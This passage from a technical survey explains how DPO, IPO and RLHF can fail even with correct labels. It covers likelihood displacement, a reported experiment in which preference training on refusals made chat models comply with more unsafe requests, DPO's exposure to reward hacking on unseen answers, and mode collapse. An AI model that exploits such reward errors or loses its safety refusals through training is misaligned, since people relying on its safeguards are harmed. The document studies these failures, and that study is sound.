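DPO and IPO can also go wrong when every label is correct. Their losses depend only on how likely the preferred answer is relative to the dispreferred one, so they can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose the preferred answer falls from 20% to 5% and the dispreferred one from 20% to 0.1%. With β at 0.1, the DPO loss on the pair drops from 0.69 to 0.52 and the IPO loss from 25 to 1.2. Because probabilities add up to one, the combined probability of all other answers to that prompt rises from 60% to almost 95%.

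### Three answers, with labels on two

Rafailov and colleagues, in their study of over-optimisation, give a minimal example. A prompt has three possible answers. One judge prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody evaluates the third. If the reference model makes the first two equally likely, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy also makes them equally likely. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) therefore both minimise the loss. The loss stays at its minimum even as the first two probabilities shrink towards zero and the third approaches one.

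IPO has the same problem here. The two labels set opposite targets for the margin, so its loss is also lowest when the margin is zero, whatever the probability of the third answer.

RLHF's KL penalty does distinguish between these policies. If the reference model splits its probability 40%, 40% and 20%, the policy (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) has a KL divergence of 1.48 from it. RLHF would favour that policy only if its reward model overrated the third answer.

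The proof that larger problems also have infinitely many minima uses the same idea. A policy is in effect a list of log-probabilities, one for each possible answer. Each labelled pair constrains only the difference between two entries, and the list has vastly more entries than the dataset has pairs. If a policy has the lowest possible loss, lowering the log-probabilities of all the labelled answers to one prompt by the same amount leaves every difference unchanged, and so the loss too. The probabilities for that prompt now add up to less than one, and giving the remainder to an unlabelled answer produces another policy with the lowest loss. Because the amount is arbitrary, there are infinitely many such policies.

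One condition of the proof is that the probabilities of the labelled answers can shift without changing the loss. A single pair meets this condition, because the probabilities of both answers can always fall together. Rafailov and colleagues use conflicting labels to meet it, but the conflict matters because it gives DPO a finite minimum, which IPO has even with a single label.

### A tree with 27 paths

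Bad minima can exist without training ever reaching them, so Rafailov and colleagues built a toy language model to test whether it does. The policy, a small recurrent network, makes three choices in a row with three options each, so it can produce 27 paths. Each path stands for an answer and each choice for a token. They first trained the network to imitate three of the paths, then gave it one preference between two of them.

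DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability during training from the labelled paths to paths outside the preference pair, mostly to a few of them. The pattern was similar with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Results varied between runs, especially for DPO, which in one run kept much of the probability on the preferred path. This variation would be expected if many policies fit the label equally well and which one training reaches depends partly on chance.

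The example is deliberately extreme in having one label for 27 paths. Real preference data cover a far smaller share of the possible answers, but real models start with much better estimates of which answers make sense.

### When the preferred answer resembles the other one

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this fall in the probability of preferred answers "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Earlier researchers had attributed it to limited model capacity, interference between many examples or tokens, or supervised fine-tuning before DPO. But Razin and colleagues also found it when training on a single prompt with one-token answers, and in models that had skipped supervised fine-tuning.

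The prompts asked whether the model would say a given statement. The researchers trained each model on one prompt at a time, with a pair such as "No" preferred to "Never". The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over runs.

| Model | Preference | Preferred token, DPO | Tokens of different meaning that gained, DPO | Preferred token, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
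| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | Yes | 88% to 1% |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | yes, Yeah | 62% to 59% |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | Maybe, No, Never | 91% to 66% |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | none of note | 99% to 95% |

The loss in the last row is harmless because the probability went to other spellings of "yes". The first row shows a real reversal of meaning, but it was temporary in the OLMo runs. "Yes" had gained about 40 percentage points after five steps of DPO, but by step 25 most of the probability had moved to a lower-case "no".

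IPO's smaller falls in preferred answers' probability on Gemma and Llama aren't good evidence that its loss is safer. Razin and colleagues had to cut its learning rate to a tenth of DPO's to keep training stable, so the IPO policies may simply have changed less.

This happens because of how a model scores tokens. Its last layer holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and the rest of the network computes a vector for the text so far. A token's score depends on how well the two vectors line up. In a simplified case, each vector is a single number, and a token's number measures how affirmative it is: 1 for Yes, −1 for No and −2 for Never. A token's score is its own number times the text's number. Training the model to favour No over Never raises the text's number. Raising it by 1 lowers No's score by 1 and Never's by 2, which widens the gap between them as intended, but it also raises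 Yes's score by 1. Starting probabilities of 60% for No, 30% for Never and 10% for Yes would become 41%, 8% and 51%.

The same thing can happen with real vectors, which have thousands of entries. When two answers are similar, most of what they share cancels out in the comparison, and training pushes along the remaining difference, which may have little to do with what made the preferred answer good. Razin and colleagues also prove that, for one pair of single-token answers, the preferred token can't lose probability if training changes only the token vectors. The displacement comes from changing the text's vector, which all the tokens share.

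For longer answers, the researchers derive a similarity score, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

H_w is the sum of the vectors that the model computes before each token of the preferred answer, H_l is the same sum for the dispreferred answer, and the dot is the inner product, which is larger when two vectors point the same way. A higher score predicts more displacement. Razin and colleagues tested this by ranking UltraFeedback pairs by score and training models with DPO on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Preferred answers lost more probability as the group's score rose, and they gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. The amount of text that differed between the two answers did not predict the losses.

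Answer length explains some of this ranking. Almost all of these vectors point in broadly similar directions, so the score tends to be high when the dispreferred answer is longer. Razin and colleagues corrected for length before using the score to filter data.

### Training on refusals that produced fewer refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. They used about 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and kept 15% of them for testing. Each model wrote two answers to each prompt. If only one answer was a refusal, the researchers labeled it as preferred. If both or neither were refusals, they used a small reward model to choose.

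The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. DPO lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on the test prompts. In effect, training the models away from one refusal in a pair made them refuse less in general. Training only on pairs in which neither answer was a refusal had the same effect.

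These answers came from the model itself just before training, so a dataset that starts out on-policy doesn't prevent displacement. But the experiment may exaggerate how fast displacement happens, because the researchers picked the highest learning rate that still lowered the loss, five times the usual rate in the original DPO experiments. They also note that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is usually harmless in that setting.

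When Razin and colleagues filtered out similar pairs, keeping only the 5% with the lowest similarity scores (fewer than 20 pairs), refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% worked too, but the rates fell again when they kept more. Adding supervised training on the preferred answers to the DPO loss also raised refusal rates, but by less than filtering did. The researchers did not try to preserve helpfulness, so some of the gain from filtering could be a general tendency to refuse.

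Filtering throws away most of the labels. That is acceptable when the aim is a single behaviour with a clear boundary, but for general helpfulness, a developer may want the model to learn the difference between two good answers.

### DPO and PPO on answers outside the data

RLHF's reward model learns from the same pairs, so it can misjudge unseen answers too. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove that any policy PPO can reach by maximising a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO can't reach some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss. Leaving out the reward model therefore doesn't protect DPO from reward hacking.

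"Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?" gives an example in which the reference model writes answers A and B half the time each and never writes C, and the only label prefers A to B. PPO ends up always writing A. DPO also allows a policy that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time, because that policy never writes B and so fits the label equally well. The methods differ here because the reference model gives C a probability of exactly zero, which makes the KL penalty in PPO infinite for any policy that writes C. A real language model gives every answer some probability, so the penalty discourages unseen answers without ruling them out.

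In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible answers, DPO raised the probability of one unseen answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated unseen answers, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

Xu and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. Models not used in the training scored the results. Helpfulness was measured relative to a public model trained on the same dataset.

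| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO in four rounds with new answers | 99.9% | −2.96 |

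Removing pairs whose answers had the same safety label made DPO much safer, as expected from the refusal experiment. But safety scores don't measure which answers gained probability, and Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing noisy or disputed labels. Removing the pairs of safe answers also eliminated the gain in helpfulness, which is a drawback of filtering in a broader task. PPO did well on both safety and helpfulness from the weaker starting model, and its helpfulness rose to +4.47 when it also had the extra fine-tuning.

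On Anthropic's dialogues, with GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's answers beat DPO's in 42% of comparisons, lost in 30% and tied in the rest. The gap was far wider on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Xu and colleagues sampled 1,000 programs for each problem from a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama and submitted the ten most promising. The supervised model solved 15.2% of the test problems and the PPO model solved 22.4%. The DPO model solved none and often produced meaningless code. Repeated rounds of DPO raised its score to only 3.2%.

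A score of zero shows that DPO training can collapse completely, but not how often well-tuned runs do. PPO's reward in this task came from running the programs against tests, so the result doesn't show how PPO performs with a learned reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* compared the methods on general tasks and found that PPO led by less than a point.

### When a fall in likelihood is harmless

Some fall in the probability of preferred answers is normal during training. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers first, so those answers resemble its own samples. On average, a model's own samples have a higher log-probability under that model than under any other, so any move away from the reference model lowers the average log-probability of its samples. Suppose the reference model produces two answers equally often and training changes the split to 90% and 10%.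 The log-probability of one answer rises by 0.59 and the other falls by 1.61, an average fall of 0.51, even though the policy may have improved.

On held-out summaries, Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates rose at first as the preferred answers became less likely on average, then declined. The argument explains a moderate fall across a whole dataset, but not why "No" loses probability when the model is training on that one preference.

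Raising the probability of preferred answers can also hurt performance. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to SLiC's, using six settings for each. A reward model compared their answers to 433 prompts with those of other chatbots. The best models gave preferred answers a middling likelihood, and a curve fitted the relationship between likelihood and win probability with about a quarter less error than a straight line. Models with the highest likelihoods recalled facts better but did not win more often. Those with the widest gaps between preferred and dispreferred answers often got worse as training continued.

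The judge was a learned scorer, so its preferences may differ from people's. Still, the results suggest that developers shouldn't aim for the highest possible likelihood. Supervised training on preferred answers, which Meta added to the DPO loss for Llama 3.1, is best seen as a way to adjust likelihood. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, adding it had little effect on performance when it barely changed the likelihood, and adding too much made the model worse.

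Shi and colleagues also look for signs that the likelihood has fallen too far. One is the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability among them. Under DPO and IPO, this entropy rose early in training and later fell, often at about the point where the win probability began to fall. They attribute the rise to tokens from the preferred answers losing their lead over reasonable alternatives, and the later fall to those tokens dropping below ones that people would not choose. With the hinge loss, the warning sign was a fall in the total probability of the top ten tokens, which makes the text more random and can lead the model to switch languages mid-answer. Both signs take little compute to monitor, and a developer could use them to stop training early.

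### What fresh samples correct

Online training gives an unseen answer a chance to be judged once it becomes common. InstructGPT's policy wrote about eight answers to each prompt. If a bad answer has a probability of 50%, eight samples will almost certainly include it. If its probability is 1%, the chance is about 8%. Sampling therefore finds the answers that matter most, but only after they have become more probable. In the refusal experiment, a policy that had begun to comply would have produced compliant answers for the judge to mark down. This probably helps explain why DPO became so much safer when Xu and colleagues repeated it with new answers.

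RLHF has another advantage over DPO and IPO when two answers are nearly equal in quality. A reward model can give two refusals almost the same score, so an update based on those scores does little to separate them. DPO starts every pair with the same weight, and IPO gives every pair the same target, however slight the difference in quality.

The KL penalty's protection depends on the reward model being roughly right about answers unlike its training data. If the reward model overrates a bad answer by 0.5 and β is 0.1, the best policy multiplies that answer's odds by 148. An answer that the reference model writes one time in a million remains rare, at about one in 6,700, but one that it writes 1% of the time rises to 60%. The penalty therefore keeps gibberish rare, because the reference model almost never writes it, but does little to prevent plausible mistakes.

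RLHF also requires computation and tuning to provide this protection, because PPO needs enough fresh answers in each batch. Xu and colleagues measured this on APPS, another set of programming problems, where their supervised model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. PPO with batches of 64 reduced that to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. The last change lets the policy move further from the original model, so a developer who copies it loses some of the KL penalty's protection.

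### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Displacement was still a recognised weakness of DPO in 2026. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* cites earlier work by Fisch and colleagues in which even preferred answers can end up with almost no probability. It also proposes a variant of DPO with an added margin to address pairs that stay in the wrong order. However, the variant's loss still depends only on the two answers' relative probability, so both can lose probability to a third.

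PEPO (Barla and colleagues, 2026) deals with unseen answers more directly. It combines several policies, so an answer stays rare if only one of them has inflated its probability. But all the policies start from the same model, and Razin and colleagues trace displacement to how a model represents its answers. If that representation leads every policy to inflate the same bad answer, PEPO won't remove it.

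## Why optimising preferences narrows the range of outputs

A policy's outputs can become less varied even when the labels are right, the reward model is accurate and training works as intended. RLHF and DPO share an objective that favours a high average reward, so training shifts probability to whichever answer most judges prefer. Only the KL penalty limits this shift, and developers usually keep its weight, β, small.

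### How a majority becomes a near-certainty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out the effect for a prompt with two answers. If a share p of the population prefers answer y, the best policy under RLHF or DPO satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × p^(1/β)

with 1 − p in place of p for the other answer. This is the closed-form optimum from the case for DPO, with shares of judges in place of rewards. Slocum and colleagues put the usual β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises p to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of people prefer y and the reference model is neutral, the best policy writes y 99.9999% of the time when β is 0.1. When β is 1, it writes y 80% of the time, matching the population.

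The reward can outweigh the KL penalty because dropping an ordinary answer adds little KL divergence. With β at 0.1, always writing one of two equally likely answers adds a penalty of 0.07. If 55% of judges prefer that answer to the other, always writing it raises the average reward by 0.1, which is more than the penalty.

Slocum and colleagues also imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality. The table shows the answers an optimally trained model would produce if the rewards matched the survey exactly and the reference model were neutral.

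| | Raise the minimum wage | Education and training | Basic income | Lower taxes on the wealthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| RLHF or DPO, β = 1 | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| RLHF or DPO, β = 0.5 | 80.7% | 10.7% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| RLHF or DPO, β = 0.1 | 99.996% | 0.004% | 0.0002% | under 0.00001% |
| IPO, β = 0.1, pairs drawn evenly | 83.2% | 9.7% | 5.0% | 2.1% |

Amplifying the majority's preference is sometimes right. If 80% of labellers spot an arithmetic error, the model should not still make that error 20% of the time. Raters disagree on 37% of the pairs in Anthropic's dialogues. Slocum and colleagues note that much of this disagreement is probably noise, which a sharper policy filters out much as a majority vote would.

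The harm is clearer when both answers are worth having. Suppose 60% of the preferred solutions to a geometry problem use one technique and 40% use another. With β at 0.1, the best policy uses the less popular technique 1.7% of the time. If only that technique works, 16 attempts have a 24% chance of including it, compared with over 99.9% for a policy that keeps the 60 to 40 split.

Real training often stops well short of the optimum. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a GRPO run on OLMo-2-7B with β set to zero. In theory, the optimal policy for that setting produces only the highest-scoring answers. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed, while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated. The percentages above therefore describe the policy that the objective favours, and a given run may end far from them.

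### A target with one peak

A common explanation for lost variety is the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty is a "reverse" KL because it averages over the policy's own answers. Lambert describes reverse KL as mode-seeking, meaning it tends to settle on one peak of a distribution. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers and has a reputation for covering every peak.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that this intuition comes from models too simple to match their target. A single bell curve can't fit two peaks, so it must sit on one or stretch across both. A language model can represent many peaks, and both divergences reach zero only when it matches the target exactly. Maximising the RLHF objective amounts to matching the best policy, π*, so the range of outputs depends on how many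 peaks π* has. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example in which a suitably chosen reward makes π* a mixture with exactly the two peaks the designer wanted.

To find the shape of π*, GX-Chen and colleagues compare any two answers:

log( π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

If the reference model finds both answers equally likely, only the rewards matter. With β at 0.001, a value the researchers describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as likely. (Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a β from one set-up may mean something different in another.)

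If two outputs have equal rewards, the last term is zero and β does not affect the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose a program gives every correct proof a reward of 1, and the reference model writes one correct proof nine times as often as another. Lowering β makes wrong proofs rarer, but the best policy still writes the first correct proof nine times as often as the second.

When two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which is more likely after optimisation. In one simulation, the reference model gave a log-probability of −4.05 to an answer with a reward of 0.75 and −5.95 to an answer with a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the second answer becomes more likely than the first when β falls below about 0.13, and in the simulation this happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

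*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with KL and entropy terms, every answer keeps some probability if the reference model gave it some. This doesn't rule out collapse, because an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ meets that condition even though nobody will ever see it. The proof is therefore compatible with the result from GX-Chen and colleagues, although it appears to contradict it. The GX-Chen result is more relevant to what users receive.

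The narrow optimum doesn't fully explain the loss of diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the ordinary runs, across a range of β, the model ended up writing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which it had favoured at the start. Under the formula, training should have preserved the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so unless that ratio was already extreme, something in the training process must have skewed it further.

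Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a likely cause. In their simplified model of training, the log-odds between outcomes i and j change at the rate

p_i × A_i − p_j × A_j

where p is an outcome's current probability and A its advantage. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 50% and 30%, and wrong answers make up the other 20%. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2, but the more common one gains at a rate of 0.10 and the other at 0.06. The leader therefore pulls ahead with no difference in quality. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable whatever the regularisation, but their theorem covers average reward alone. A KL penalty adds a pull back towards the reference model's ratio, which may be too weak to matter when β is tiny.

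### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already traced part of the problem to the reference model. The paper assumes a perfect reward model and sets β to 1, so that training doesn't amplify the majority's preference. Even then, the policy matches the judges' preferences only if the reference model gives the answers equal probability. In the extreme case, which the paper calls preference collapse, the reference model almost never writes a particular answer, and the trained policy hardly writes it either. If the reference model writes an answer 1% of the time and 70% of judges prefer it, the best policy writes it 2.3% of the time.

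This argument and the one from GX-Chen and colleagues use the same formula but concern different parts of it. The table shows how often the best policy writes answer A when 70% of judges prefer it.

| How often the reference model writes A | β = 1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 65% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 70% | 94% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 95% | 99.3% | 99.998% |

A large β preserves the reference model's bias, and a small β exaggerates the judges' majority. No single β gives 70% in all three rows. Both teams conclude that the target needs to change, and Xiao and colleagues add that stopping training early can reduce the bias but not remove it.

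Xiao and colleagues want the policy to reproduce the 70 to 30 split in preferences, while GX-Chen and colleagues want it to give equal probability to every answer above a quality threshold. Reproducing the split suits questions of opinion, where the size of a majority is informative. Equal probability suits searches for proofs or candidate drugs, where a rare solution may be as useful as a common one.

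Xiao and colleagues offer evidence that preference collapse happens in practice. They sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the reference model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were spread more evenly. This is weak evidence about opinions. Two long texts almost always differ greatly in probability, partly because of their length, as the researchers acknowledge. A model can also express an opinion often while giving each of its thousands of wordings a tiny probability. A better test would add up the probabilities of all the wordings of each opinion.

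### What IPO's bounded reward changes

As the two-answer example showed, IPO's bounded reward reduces the tilt towards the majority but doesn't remove it, and the tilt grows as β falls. With a neutral reference model and a β of about 0.25, IPO can come close to proportional output. A 60% majority gets 60% of the output and an 80% majority gets 77%. But a 99% majority gets only 88%, so an answer that one judge in a hundred prefers would appear 12% of the time, which would be a poor result if that preference came from a careless label.

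Under IPO, the reference model's bias still affects the output. If the reference model writes response A 10% of the time and 70% of judges prefer it, IPO with β at 0.1 raises A to 45%, while RLHF and DPO raise it to 99.8%. If judges are evenly split, all three methods leave A at 10%, whatever the value of β.

### Judges who prefer familiar text

The formulas so far treat the judges' preferences as the target. Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that these preferences are biased, because annotators tend to favour text that feels familiar. A language model gives familiar text a high probability, so annotators tend to reward answers that the reference model already writes often.

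As with sycophancy, training amplifies even a slight bias in the judges' choices. Suppose two answers are equally good, the reference model writes the more familiar one 90% of the time, and 55% of judges choose it because it is familiar. With β at 0.1, the best RLHF or DPO policy writes the familiar answer 98.5% of the time, and the best IPO policy about 94%. Without the bias, all three methods would keep the reference model's 90%.

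RLHF, DPO and IPO all inherit judges' bias towards familiar text because it is in the preference labels, which don't record whether a judge chose an answer for its quality or its familiarity. Researchers also find the two difficult to separate, since common phrasing is often clearer. A correction that only penalised familiar text would also remove some of that clarity.

### Changing the penalty

The most direct remedy is to drop the reference model from the objective, which Xiao and colleagues do by replacing the KL penalty with a reward for entropy. With the right weight on entropy, the best policy matches the reward model's preferences exactly. In practice, OPT-1.3B trained this way began to write nonsense, because most strings of tokens are meaningless and the reward model had not been trained to score them. Its perplexity, which is usually lower for more natural text, was 2,344, compared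 with about 7 under ordinary RLHF.

The repaired version uses the entropy reward only for answers to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. On Llama-2-7B with β at 1, this reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29%, from 2.23 to 1.57. With β at 0.1, the best reduction was 13%. But at β = 1 the average answer grew from 108 tokens to 254. The output also became less varied by the paper's own measure of entropy, which fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the method was designed to spread probability more widely.

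Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but give it a separate weight. The KL penalty combines two terms: a cost for answers that the reference model finds unlikely, and a reward for entropy. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, puts a weight of β on the cost and α on the entropy. The best policy becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp( r(y) / α )

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF or DPO. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the three rows of the earlier table become 65%, 70% and 74%, so the policy stays close to the judges' 70% whatever probabilities the reference model assigns.

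Raising the sampling temperature soon produces gibberish. Soft Preference Learning instead flattens the distribution over whole answers without changing their order. With Mistral-7B-Instruct trained on Anthropic's dialogues, it gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO at higher temperatures on all nine combinations of measures, and beat every sampling method tested on six of them.

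On the hardest GSM8K problems, the method solved 10% more than DPO when each problem was attempted 128 times. DPO did better on easy and medium problems, where variety mostly adds wrong answers. Quality also fell as α rose, so the paper recommends setting α well short of full proportionality.

In *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared Soft Preference Learning with their own method, QEMPO, which maximises entropy while keeping average reward at or above a set minimum. They trained four models on UltraFeedback, measured diversity as an average of lexical, semantic and syntactic scores, and used GPT-4o to score quality on MT-Bench. Their baseline is labelled RLHF but appears to be DPO with β at 0.01.

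| Model | Diversity: baseline | Soft Preference Learning | QEMPO | Quality: baseline | Soft Preference Learning | QEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 40.4 | 42.7 | 42.9 | 6.30 | 6.29 | 6.54 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41.8 | 43.6 | 43.8 | 5.68 | 5.15 | 5.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.0 | 40.8 | 38.7 | 7.90 | 7.82 | 7.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.0 | 37.2 | 39.2 | 7.80 | 6.71 | 7.84 |

Soft Preference Learning raised diversity on three models but made the largest one worse in both respects. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the method's separate weights, but the settings are a more likely cause, because QEMPO-KL, a second version of their method, has the same loss as Soft Preference Learning with the weights written differently.

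QEMPO did better than the baseline throughout, although its quality gains on the two larger models are within the variation between runs. Its theory doesn't explain the results. QEMPO is guaranteed to have higher entropy than QEMPO-KL only under a condition that the chosen settings don't meet, and at those settings its optimum would amplify majorities even more than the baseline's. The offline loss also doesn't enforce the minimum reward. The gains may depend on training for a single pass at a low learning rate, which leaves the policy far from any optimum.

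Switching to forward KL is a smaller change. GX-Chen and colleagues derive its best policy, in which an answer's probability is β × π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to two answers, 70% of judges prefer one of them, and β is 0.1. The less popular answer then gets a probability of 5.5% under forward KL and 0.02% under reverse KL. Forward KL therefore leaves much more probability on less popular answers, but it still concentrates probability as β falls, and it keeps equally rewarded answers in the same ratio as in the reference model. It can also reduce accuracy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better for training a small Qwen model on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the output too random.

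### Changing the rewards or the pairs

GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards and leave the penalty unchanged. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), takes the good answer that the reference model is most likely to produce and gives each rarer good answer a bonus of β times the gap in log-probability between the two. If the reference model produces 1 nine times as often as 2 and β is 0.1, the bonus for 2 is 0.22, just enough to make the two equally likely. In the experiment with 1 and 2 as the answers, many MARA runs came close to an even split.

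The gains were more mixed for open-ended writing. On creative questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with MARA and reverse KL scored 1.45 on a reward model not used in training, compared with 1.28 for RLOO. It also gave more distinct kinds of answer on average, 4.14 compared with 3.88 for RLOO. Its semantic diversity, which compares the meanings of answers, was slightly lower, at 0.186 compared with 0.192, and both were below the untrained model's 0.220. In a drug-design task, MARA found more high-scoring molecules, but at one threshold they covered fewer structurally distinct groups.

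MARA also removes a safeguard against reward model errors. Its bonus is largest for answers that the reference model almost never writes, which a learned reward model is most likely to score wrongly. If the reward model gives gibberish a passing score, MARA's target makes it as likely as the best ordinary answer. The method is safer when a program checks the answers instead of a learned reward model.

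Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the share of the current group of samples that has the same outcome. If six of eight answers are "1" and two are "2", and all have an original reward of 1, each "1" gets 1.33 and each "2" gets 4. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the adjusted version found all four. The method requires a way to recognise when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but hard for essays. *MaD-RL* (2026) also relies on counting outcomes, and the desired distribution must be known in advance.

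A developer can instead keep the DPO loss and change the preference pairs. Pan and colleagues cite Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), who increased diversity this way. One option is to take several answers that pass a quality threshold and label the rarest as preferred, which counteracts the judges' preference for familiar text. The label then no longer shows which answer is better, so quality depends entirely on the threshold. If weak answers pass, training will favour the unusual ones.

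## Output diversity and predictability as measured

In most experiments, preference training makes a model's outputs less varied, though by very different amounts. PPO has reduced the variety of summaries but has had little effect on the variety of answers to general instructions. DPO has removed from a few per cent to more than a third of the variety remaining when it began. In Olmo 3, a family of open models, the biggest loss came during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began.

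A model with a narrow range of outputs is easier to predict because it gives much the same answer each time. That answer can still be wrong, and the model's confidence may be a poor guide to how often it is right.

### Counting different answers

Researchers usually measure output diversity by sampling a batch of answers to one prompt, often 16, comparing them with one another and averaging the result over many prompts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses four measures of this kind.

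The first counts distinct word sequences. It takes every run of one to five tokens in the batch, counts how many are different, and divides by the number that random text of the same length would contain. For a vocabulary of V tokens and a batch with T runs, of which U are different, the score is

U / ( V × ( 1 − ((V − 1) / V)^T ) )

With a vocabulary of 100,000, for example, 3,000 random draws would produce about 2,955 different tokens. A 3,000-token batch with 600 different tokens therefore scores 600/2,955, or about 0.20. Dividing by the number expected from random draws keeps long answers from scoring badly just because they repeat common words.

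Embedding distance measures how much answers differ in meaning. A separate network turns each answer into a vector, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The score is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, averaged over all pairs. It is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and 1 if they are unrelated.

The logical disagreement score comes from a classifier that estimates whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Answers that imply each other score 0, logically unrelated answers score 1, and answers that mostly contradict each other score above 1.

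The Vendi score measures the effective number of distinct answers, using the same embeddings as the distance measure. It is exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the answers' similarity matrix, each divided by the number of answers. For sixteen answers, the score ranges from 1 if all are identical to 16 if all are unrelated. If the answers form two unrelated groups of eight identical answers, the score is 2 and the average embedding distance is 0.53. If fifteen are identical and one is unrelated, the score is 1.26 and the average distance is 0.13.

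When answers can match exactly, as in a survey, diversity is simpler to measure. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) defines the effective number of choices as one divided by the probability that two independent answers match. If three answers have shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, that probability is 54%, which gives about 1.9 effective choices.

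Researchers can also measure variety across prompts by comparing one answer to each of many prompts. A model that always answers a given question the same way has no variety per prompt, but its answers can still vary widely across prompts because the questions differ. Starting every reply with the same phrase reduces variety across prompts.

These measures can disagree. Sixteen rewordings of one idea have many distinct word sequences and almost no embedding distance.

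### PPO and DPO from the same starting model

In 2023, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues published an early controlled comparison of PPO with supervised fine-tuning. As Skobelev and colleagues summarise it, PPO made summaries less varied, both per prompt and across prompts, on several measures of wording and meaning. For general instructions, the study found no meaningful difference. It also found that PPO performed better on prompts unlike those in training, so a developer might accept less varied summaries in exchange.

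*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to DPO and two related methods, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, and ORPO combines a preference term with supervised training and needs no reference model. Each method trained the same fine-tuned LLaMA-7B model on a mix of instruction-following and safety preferences. Each trained model then wrote 16 answers per prompt. The table gives the average embedding distance at a sampling temperature of 1.

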